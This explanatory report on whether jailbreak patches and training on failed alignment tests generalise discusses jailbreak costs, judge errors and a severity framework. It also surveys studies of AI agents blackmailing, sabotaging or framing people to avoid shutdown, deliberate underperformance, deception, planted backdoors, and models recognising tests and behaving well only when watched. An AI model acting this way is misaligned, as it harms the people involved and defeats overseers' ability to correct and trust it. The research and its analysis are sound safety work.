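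The test is too strict for other uses. A company that wants fewer casual users to get abusive text from a chatbot can gain a lot from a defence that a well-funded team could break, and Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers. The test also does little to distinguish a patch from a more general fix, because almost every defence fails it. For that comparison, the cost of a successful attack is more informative than whether one exists. FAR.AI estimates that finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and that its search on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol cost more than $14,200 without finding one. It used a basic set of known attacks, which it calls "a floor, not a ceiling", so the larger figure is little guide to what an adaptive attacker would have to spend.

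### Counting harmless requests that the model refuses

The test plan also needs to measure over-refusal, because a model that refuses everything passes all four steps. Testers give the model borderline requests before and after the fix and use the same judge to count refusals. Ordinary questions about cooking or spelling are too easy, since a model can answer all of them and still refuse anything that mentions a weapon.

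The borderline requests should resemble the jailbreak that the fix targeted, because over-refusal is most likely on similar requests. A developer that has trained a model to resist role-play jailbreaks should test it on harmless role-play. After the fix for past-tense jailbreaks, the right test would have been ordinary questions about history. Some requests should also come mid-conversation, after the model has refused something.

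Scale AI's *Fortress*, a benchmark on weapons, terrorism and crime, pairs each of more than 1,000 expert-written adversarial prompts with a harmless one. It measures how much potentially harmful content a model produces and how often the model refuses the harmless prompts. The pairing makes it harder for a model to do well by reacting to the topic alone. A model that refuses both prompts in a pair has probably responded to the topic, and one that answers both has missed the harmful purpose.

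Young's results show why neither number is enough alone. Guardrails in the LlamaGuard family allowed 97% to 99% of harmless prompts, which would look excellent in a test of over-refusal, but they caught only 4.5% to 21.8% of harmful ones. Overall accuracy isn't enough either, because it depends on the proportion of harmless prompts in the test.

When a fix is judged on two numbers, it is clearly better only if one improves and the other doesn't get worse. If one improves and the other gets worse, a developer can make one number equal and compare the other, as Peng and colleagues did by adjusting their filter's threshold. Fine-tuning has no such threshold, but a developer can train several versions with different proportions of harmless data and compare the fixes at the same refusal rate. If an apparent general fix loses its advantage over the control model in this comparison, it only made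 the model more cautious.

### When the judge is wrong

Both measures depend on a judge, and judges make mistakes. Jiang, Li and colleagues write in *SceneJailEval* that the usual methods give a yes-or-no verdict, whether by matching phrases, running a classifier for toxic text or asking a language model. Chu, Li and colleagues write in *JADES* (2025) that existing methods often misread answers and disagree with people's judgements. They propose scoring an answer in parts instead of giving one verdict.

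Judge errors matter most when a fix has worked. Let $p$ be the true attack success rate, $s$ the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and $e$ the share of safe answers that it wrongly counts as harmful. The measured rate is then

$$r = s\,p + e\,(1-p)$$

Suppose a judge catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 3% of safe ones. If the true attack success rate before the fix is 30%, the measured rate is 29.1%, which is close enough. If the fix cuts the true rate to 1%, the measured rate is 3.9%, and about three-quarters of the counted successes are mistakes. The developer would underestimate its own fix, and two fixes with true rates of 1% and 0.1% would look almost the same. Solving the formula for $p$ corrects the rate if people have checked enough answers to estimate $s$ and $e$ on the model in question. Both values can change when training changes how the model writes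 its refusals.

Marking a harmful answer safe is a more dangerous error than flagging a harmless one, because nobody looks at the answers a judge has marked safe. After a successful fix there are few flagged answers, so people can read all of them, but they should also read a random sample of the rest. Judges are also models, and Nasr and colleagues warn that other systems can exploit their weaknesses. An automated attacker that learns from a judge's score may find harmless answers that the judge counts as harmful. A model trained on the same score may learn to give harmful answers that the judge marks safe, as probably happened to some extent in *MART*.

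### Grading the jailbreaks that remain

An attack success rate counts a rude poem and working malware as one success each. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, published version 1.0 of a framework for grading the severity of jailbreaks. It covers jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* compares it to CVSS, the standard scale for rating software vulnerabilities, and describes four scores from 0 to 3:

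| Score | What 0 means | What 3 means |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak offers nothing beyond existing models and tools | The model performs about as well as one with no safeguards |
| Capability scope | It works for one specific action or target | It works on at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer it | A novice can use it to automate an attack with little effort |
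| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes heavy spending, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The first two scores measure severity and the other two measure likelihood, and together they give a final rating from low to critical. Capability gain limits how high or low the rating can go, so an easy and widely known jailbreak that adds nothing to what attackers can already do stays near the bottom. A jailbreak that scores zero can still be harmful, but the Forum leaves such cases to a company's ordinary policies and security ratings.

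The last two scores could show progress that a success rate does not show. If retraining leaves a model open only to jailbreaks that need an expert and a large budget, an adaptive attacker may still succeed every time. But the remaining jailbreaks would score near 0 for ease of discovery, while the old ones scored 3. Scope is also useful, because a jailbreak that works for several unrelated kinds of attack calls for a broader fix than one that works on a single target.

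The framework is new, and the Forum advised against relying on it during a comment period ending December 21, 2026. The framework also measures capability gain against a baseline of the tools available at the time, so the same jailbreak may score 2 one year and 0 a few years later without any change to the model. A developer comparing a model before and after a fix should therefore grade both versions against the same baseline.

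Kumari writes in *Explained* that the scores are meant to help organisations decide which vulnerabilities to fix first. At present, developers mostly decide this for themselves. Anthropic had published an early draft of its own severity framework, developed with partner organisations, in July 2026, and Tom's Hardware notes that the Forum's version is strikingly similar. Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, writes from experience in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that developers listen to reports of jailbreaks but dispute how severe they are, set their own timetable for updates, and give no guarantee that they will act. A shared scale would give outside testers and developers a common basis for arguing about severity, although they could still disagree about the scores.

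## How far does the record apply to training on failed alignment evaluations?

When a developer trains a model on an alignment evaluation it failed, how well the fix generalises depends on the training material. As with jailbreaks, training on examples that closely copy the evaluation has improved the score but barely changed behaviour on other tests. Training on several different tests at once, or on explanations of why an action is right, has generalised better.

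### The inference and its premises

The argument from jailbreaks to alignment evaluations has four premises:

1. Training on a failed evaluation is the same procedure as training on a discovered jailbreak.
2. That procedure mostly repairs cases that resemble the training data.
3. In use, a model meets situations that differ from the evaluation as much as a new jailbreak family differs from an old one.
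4. Some of the failures that remain will occur in use, and they will matter.

If all four premises hold, passing an evaluation after training on it is weak evidence of how a model will behave in other situations. Each premise can fail separately. For example, a developer could accept the first three and still consider the repaired model good enough because nobody is searching for the remaining failures.

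### A similar procedure with a harder target

Anthropic's work on agentic misalignment began with something very close to the patching loop. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which a model working as an agent in a fictional organisation has an unethical way to reach its goal or avoid being shut down. It can blackmail an engineer in one test, and sabotage research or frame someone for a crime in the others. Claude 4 models, Anthropic's most advanced at the time of the original tests, sometimes did these things.

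The team had Claude write tens of thousands of similar scenarios, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did not take the misaligned action the scenario invited, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on them. The average rate of misaligned actions across the three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. Training against jailbreaks usually works much better than this on the attacks it covers.

The target responses were the weak point. The team generated new ones with extra instructions, such as to act openly and within established rules, and deleted the instructions before training. The new responses contained more reasoning about the ethical choice, and training on them cut the rate to about 3%. Nearly tripling the data lowered it to about 1%.

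A correct response to a jailbreak is easy to write, because one of 20 stock refusals will do. In an alignment test, the model usually has to continue a legitimate task without taking the bad option, so a refusal could be another kind of failure. Scoring the responses automatically is also harder. Kutasov and colleagues tried selecting them with the preference model, which scores answers during Claude's reward training, and this worked even worse than filtering out the transcripts with bad behaviour. They think the preference model was poor at recognising good behaviour in such scenarios.

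Training on good examples can also produce bad behaviour. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports fine-tuning models on examples that were all appropriate in their own context, then testing them in contexts where the same behaviour is inappropriate. The share of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4%, depending on the model, to 29.2–51.1% on gender equality, and from at most 2.4% to 11.9–31.2% on privacy. These results show that checking each training example is not enough, though they don't show how often ordinary fine-tuning causes the problem, because the tests used only contexts where the trained behaviour was wrong. Over-refusal is a similar error, but users notice it quickly because the model refuses their requests.

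### How far the repairs reach

To check whether training on copied scenarios was a general fix or only a patch, Kutasov and colleagues then put the trained models through a separate automated audit that covers many kinds of misbehaviour. The training had sharply cut blackmail and sabotage in the original tests, but it did not reduce misalignment in the audit. The researchers call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without making it much rarer.

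Anthropic's released models fit this account. Anthropic trained only two of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on the copied scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training data it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models. Those models also differ from Sonnet 4.5 in other ways, so the comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled experiment.

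The broadest study of such repairs reports much better results. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to repair ten failures, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking and reward hacking, in open models with two to seven billion parameters. Each agent proposed a training method, ran it for about 30 minutes on one chip, saw the scores, and repeated the process for up to 48 hours. The agents could not use examples from the benchmarks or include them in the training data.

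Every failure had between three and five benchmarks. For each benchmark $b$, the study measured the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b-\text{baseline}_b}{\text{optimum}_b-\text{baseline}_b}$$

A value of 1 is a perfect score, 0 is no change from the untrained model, and a negative value means training made the model worse. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these values. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third has an ordinary average of 53% but a geometric mean of zero, so the agents had to improve on every benchmark to score well.

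Each failure also had a held-out benchmark that the agents never saw. Chen, Wen and Kirchner required it to test the same mechanism as the other benchmarks but to draw on a different domain or on fresh scenarios. Five of the ten show how they applied this rule:

| Failure | Benchmarks the agents worked on | Held-out benchmark | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | Three parts of MASK, which tests whether a model lies under pressure | DeceptionBench | A different incentive to deceive |
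| Prompt injection | Open-Prompt-Injection, Tensor Trust | InjecAgent | An agent that uses tools |
| Power seeking | MACHIAVELLI text adventures, InstrumentalEval | Other MACHIAVELLI games | The games |
| Privacy violation | ConfAIde, PrivacyLens, part of PrivaCI-Bench | The rest of PrivaCI-Bench, on European data protection law | The regulation |
| Jailbreaks | HarmBench, and PAIR and GCG attacks from JailbreakBench | StrongREJECT | The attack family and the grading method |

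The highest-scoring method beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark for all ten failures. Chen, Wen and Kirchner then chose one leading method per failure and tested it with Petri, an auditing tool. In Petri, one language model invents scenarios and talks to the model under test, and another scores the worst behaviour from 1 (safe) to 10. The trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every failure. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

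Lying under pressure and lying on instruction are different faults, according to Chen, Wen and Kirchner, and a repair for one need not fix the other. They deliberately chose held-out benchmarks that share one mechanism, to test whether a repair carries over to new data. Most of their held-out tests are therefore closer to altered variants of a known jailbreak than to a new family of jailbreaks. A developer who repairs lying under pressure still can't assume that the model has stopped lying in other situations.

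The variety of tests mattered a great deal. When a team of agents worked on only one prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other benchmarks, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened it by 11.9% on the other. Chen, Wen and Kirchner repeated the experiment with jailbreaks, giving three teams one benchmark each. All three improved on their own benchmark, but the average change on the others was within 0.03 of zero on a 0-to-1 scale. Some methods had raised the score by teaching the model to refuse more. On HarmBench, methods that failed a separate check for over-refusal closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for those that passed.

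Benchmark gains also didn't carry over evenly to the audits. For two failures, the study audited methods from different points in the ranking. Lower scores are safer.

| Rank on the benchmarks | Audit score for deception | Audit score for prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Around the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
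| Top | 5.7 | 2.1 |

For prompt injection, the top method removed most of the problem. For deception, the best method closed 82% of the gap on its benchmarks, but the top method in the audits went only about 28% of the way from the untrained score to a perfect 1. Methods ranked in the middle on the benchmarks did as well in the audits as those at the top, so the final benchmark gains brought no visible benefit. The comparison covers four methods for each of two failures, and the researchers say it can't show whether audit results really level off as benchmark scores rise.

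Scores on following instructions fell after training on each of the ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, though every drop was within the margin of error that the study allowed. In a trial on a large commercial model, a Claude Sonnet 5 agent used about 2,400 training examples to raise an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to 65% on an audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. Because the agent was optimising for that same audit, the result shows how quickly such a score can rise but is weak evidence of how far the improvement carries over beyond it.

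### Training on reasons instead of cases

Kutasov and colleagues found that training on material very different from the failed tests gave wider protection. In their "difficult advice" dataset, a user describes an ethical dilemma in which breaking a rule or evading oversight would achieve a reasonable goal, and the assistant gives careful advice. The human faces the choice, the assistant has no tools, and nobody threatens to shut it down. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations reduced blackmail, sabotage and framing as much as training on 85 million tokens of copied scenarios. The model also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on an older version of Anthropic's audit.

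The quality of the answers mattered most here too. Claude drafted each answer, then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave. The rate of misaligned actions was 19% without the rewriting step and about 1% with it.

In a separate experiment, the team trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories in which an AI behaves well, then fine-tuned it. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the principles behind good behaviour can work better than demonstrations alone, and that doing both works best.

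These explanations rest on a theory of why Claude 4 failed. Almost all of its safety training was chat conversations without tools, so the team thinks that in an unfamiliar agentic setting the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, where stories about AI often end badly. The same model misbehaved more when the test gave it a name other than Claude, which fits the theory. If the theory is right, the failure had one broad cause that general training could address. Jailbreaks work in many ways, and no one has found a single cause like this behind all of them.

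Anthropic describes a more controlled experiment on its Alignment Science Blog. Researchers first taught two models different explanations of the values behind a set of cheese preferences, then trained both on identical examples of those preferences. Each model extended the values in its own explanation to new areas such as art, transport and political opinions. The difference must therefore have come from the explanations.

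The evidence that training on reasons carries over better is promising but incomplete. In the blackmail experiments, answers with more ethical reasoning were also better written and fit the constitution better, so the effect of the reasoning can't be isolated. Anthropic ran the experiments on its own models with its own audit, and Kutasov and colleagues warn that they can't rule out harmful behaviour in scenarios their tests miss. The training method may matter as much as the content. When Chen, Wen and Kirchner restricted their agents to ordinary fine-tuning on sycophancy, the best method closed 4.5% of the gap, even with complete freedom over the data. Allowing a training term that keeps the model close to a frozen copy of itself raised that to 18.7%. They didn't run the held-out tests on these versions.

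### Failures that appear only in some contexts

Standard tests can also miss a failure that further training has confined to a narrow set of situations. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that models fine-tuned to write insecure code sometimes became misaligned in general, for example by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. This is known as emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ordinary safety data repairs it, by fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat.

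After training on 10,000 chat examples, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When a system prompt asked for answers formatted as Python code, the rate was 0.41%, compared with zero for the original GPT-4o. The paper describes this as ten times the rate without the code format, but the 0.1% rate it gives elsewhere would make it about four times. Either way, chat training removed most of the misalignment, and what remained appeared mostly when prompts resembled the original bad data.

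Mixing the insecure code with chat data in a single round of training hid the problem much better. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 22.3% of the time when the questions used the code format. A developer who tested only the standard questions would have released the model. Dubiński and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which misalignment that had emerged from reward hacking became dependent on context after further training on human feedback.

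Another attempt to reduce misalignment adds a system prompt during training that makes the bad behaviour seem requested. In one case, this cut the rate at which a model claimed to be Hitler from 31% to almost zero when the model was tested without a system prompt. Including the training prompt raised the rate to nearly 100%. For some of the trained models, even a prompt telling them never to adopt unexpected characters brought the behaviour back at substantial rates.

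These results concern misalignment that researchers had put into the models, and the effect may be less common than the examples suggest. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that only 2 of 12 open models developed emergent misalignment consistently, and that stopping training early could prevent it. Hubinger and colleagues showed in 2024 that bad behaviour planted behind a trigger phrase can survive later safety training that doesn't include the trigger. LAT weakened planted backdoors even when the triggers were unknown, but it needed examples of the bad behaviour.

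Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, propose a mechanism that could produce this pattern. Suppose a model behaves as if it contained several policies, each a complete way of responding to every situation, and used policy $\pi_i$ with probability $w_i$:

$$\pi_w(y\mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\pi_i(y\mid x)$$

Reinforcement learning may then change the probabilities and leave the policies as they are. Let $r_i$ be the average reward that policy $i$ earns on the training tasks, $\bar r$ the average over the whole mixture, and $\eta_i$ the adjustable number that sets $w_i$. Training then changes $\eta_i$ at the rate

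$$\dot\eta_i = w_i\,(r_i-\bar r)$$

Policies with below-average reward become less common, and in the long run only those with the highest reward remain. If two policies behave equally well in training, the formula does not favour the one that also behaves well elsewhere. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that the more common of the two becomes even more common relative to the other.

They built such models to test the mechanism in practice. In one experiment, every question included a year. One policy answered questions up to 2024 and refused later ones, and two others did the same with cutoffs of 2025 and 2026. Before reinforcement learning, the model used the 2024 policy 78% of the time. Training on 2025 questions made it use the 2025 policy 81% of the time, and training on 2026 questions made it use the 2026 policy 96% of the time. After each round, the model did well on the year it had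 just trained on, but its accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero. The paper calls this "whack-a-mole".

The design partly determined the result, because all three policies refused questions from 2027, so training had no better policy to select. Barzdukas and colleagues present the experiment as proof that such failures are possible, and say that it may not resemble natural ones. They used multiple-choice questions and mostly a small model with one billion parameters. The experiment adds to the jailbreak record an example in which every repair succeeds completely but the developer learns nothing about the next situation.

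### Models that recognise a test

Alignment evaluations also face a problem that barely affects jailbreak tests. A model that behaves well because it recognises an alignment test may behave differently outside tests. With jailbreaks, the developer wants the model to recognise the attack and refuse.

OpenAI's Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, studied how often this kind of reasoning appears in o3, a 2025 reasoning model that OpenAI has since replaced. They used tests from an earlier project on training models not to scheme, carried out with Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models. During capabilities training, the share of alignment tests in which o3 wrote that it might be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. The model also reasoned more about graders, hidden checks and rewards, which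 they call metagaming. This happened before any safety training, so the habit didn't come from training on alignment tests.

They then compared the model late in that stage with the version released after alignment training. Two of the tests came out very differently: one in which the model is under pressure to falsify safety records, and one in which it can deliberately underperform to avoid an unwelcome consequence.

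| Test | Measure | Before alignment training | Released model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying records | Misaligned actions | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| | Metagaming | 54.9% | 2.7% |
| Deliberate underperformance | Misaligned actions | 1.7% | 10.8% |
| | Metagaming | 23.5% | 54.5% |

A developer looking only at the first test would report a nearly perfect repair, while results on the second got six times worse. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they can't yet tell whether o3 improved on the first test because it learned to act well for the right reasons or because it learned not to write down its thoughts about the test. The figures cover all the alignment training between the two versions, so they don't measure the effect of training on these tests alone.

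Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives more direct evidence. Anthropic trained it on copies of the blackmail tests and looked inside the model for signs that it recognised them. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that researchers found internal features linked to artificial or test-like situations, and that these were active during the blackmail scenario. Suppressing them made the model mention tests less and, in some cases, misbehave more. Even with them suppressed, it was at least as aligned as earlier Claude models, so recognising the test explained only part of the improvement.

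Such cases are hard to catch by reading transcripts. In another post on its Alignment Science Blog, about audits in simulated deployments, Anthropic describes choosing examples in which the model never mentioned a test, but says this is far from enough to rule out subtler forms of test recognition.

### Ordinary use and hostile use

A defense against jailbreaks has to hold against someone who keeps trying. Many alignment failures happen while a model is doing ordinary work for a person who wants it to behave well, and for these the average failure rate matters more than the worst case. Suppose agents carry out a million tasks a day and misbehave in one task in 10,000, causing 100 failures a day. Training that cuts the rate by 90% leaves 10 failures a day, which removes 90% of the harm if each failure does about the same damage. For an attacker who needs one success and starts with the same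 one-in-10,000 chance per attempt, that cut only raises the expected number of attempts from 10,000 to 100,000, which an automated attack can make.

By this standard, several weak repairs look much better. Sonnet 4's drop from 22% to 15% would be a poor defence against an attacker, but it would prevent about a third of the failures in situations like the tests. The gains on deception in Chen, Wen and Kirchner's audit would also be worth having, though the models still often deceived the auditor.

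The average failure rate is a poor guide when one failure could cause a disaster, which is why Ziegler and colleagues tried to remove rare failures completely. It is also a poor guide when situations in use differ from those in the test, because the developer hasn't measured the average there. Copies of one model will tend to fail in the same way in the same situation, so a rare situation that becomes common can cause many failures at once.

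In the worst cases, the model itself may also be an adversary. Barzdukas and colleagues based their experiments on the possibility that a deceptive model could behave well in training to avoid being changed, then pursue other goals afterwards. Such a model would choose when to misbehave, much as an attacker chooses a prompt, so a low average rate of misbehavior in tests would offer little reassurance. These studies contain no evidence that current models do this, and the experiment with years did not require a model with such intentions.

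People usually find out about jailbreaks because the attacker knows that the attack worked, and many attackers publish it or report it for a reward. Peng and colleagues built their rapid response method on the assumption that a developer will learn of each new jailbreak. But when a model quietly deceives someone or misreports its own work, the person affected may never know. Chen, Wen and Kirchner make the related point that their agents would have nothing to improve if a failure were too new or too rare to have a benchmark.

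Training on the failures people notice can also reduce reports of failures more than it reduces the failures themselves. Suppose a model commits 1,000 obvious failures and 1,000 hidden ones in a month, and people report 90% of the obvious ones and 5% of the hidden ones, or 950 in all. If the developer trains on the reports and eliminates the obvious failures, reports fall by 95%, to 50, but the true number of failures only halves. Schoen and Nitishinskaya raise a similar concern about OpenAI's practice. They argue that when developers turn misbehaviour caught in use into evaluations and train against them, the training may favour models that behave well only where someone is watching.

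### Two readings of the evidence

On one reading, good behaviour after this kind of training is weak evidence of alignment. A developer wants to know whether the training repaired the failure in general or only in the situations it covered. Seeing the model pass the test changes the odds between the two as follows:

$$\frac{P(\text{general}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{patch}\mid\text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{general})}{P(\text{patch})}\times\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{general})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{patch})}$$

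If the test resembles the training data, the model will almost certainly pass whether training repaired it generally or only patched the specific failures. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, and a pass leaves the developer about as uncertain as before. If a generally repaired model would pass a held-out test 90% of the time and a patched one 30% of the time, a pass would triple the odds that the repair is general. Passing two such tests would multiply the odds by nine if the tests were independent.

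This argument does not depend on a comparison with jailbreaks. It is also consistent with the finding that training on reasons carries over better, because a developer can learn that only from tests outside the training data. It does not mean that a patched model is misaligned. The strongest evidence for it is the experiment in which Claude models stopped blackmailing people in the original test but did no better in the audit. Cases where models recognised a test strengthen the argument, because a model may recognise a held-out evaluation as a test even when its scenario is new.

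On the other reading, jailbreaks are a poor model for alignment failures. People search for jailbreaks and start again after every patch, but nobody searches this way for prompts that will make an agent blackmail its employer. Alignment failures may come from a few broad gaps in training, which developers can fill without listing every situation in them. The best evidence is that training a model on advice to people facing ethical dilemmas changed what it did when it faced one itself, with tools, in a different format and with no user to advise. No jailbreak experiment has shown training on so little data carrying over to such a different setting.

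This reading also explains why results differ so much between studies. Training on copies of one test or on a single benchmark produced narrow repairs, while training on principles or against several tests produced wider ones. Jailbreak patching mostly uses narrow training, so its failures may reflect how developers trained the models rather than the limits of training. But the reading assumes that a few broad causes lie behind most alignment failures, and the evidence for that covers mainly one failure, in one company's models. The audits of small open models found less progress on deception, where a broad repair would be most valuable, than on the other failure the researchers examined in detail.
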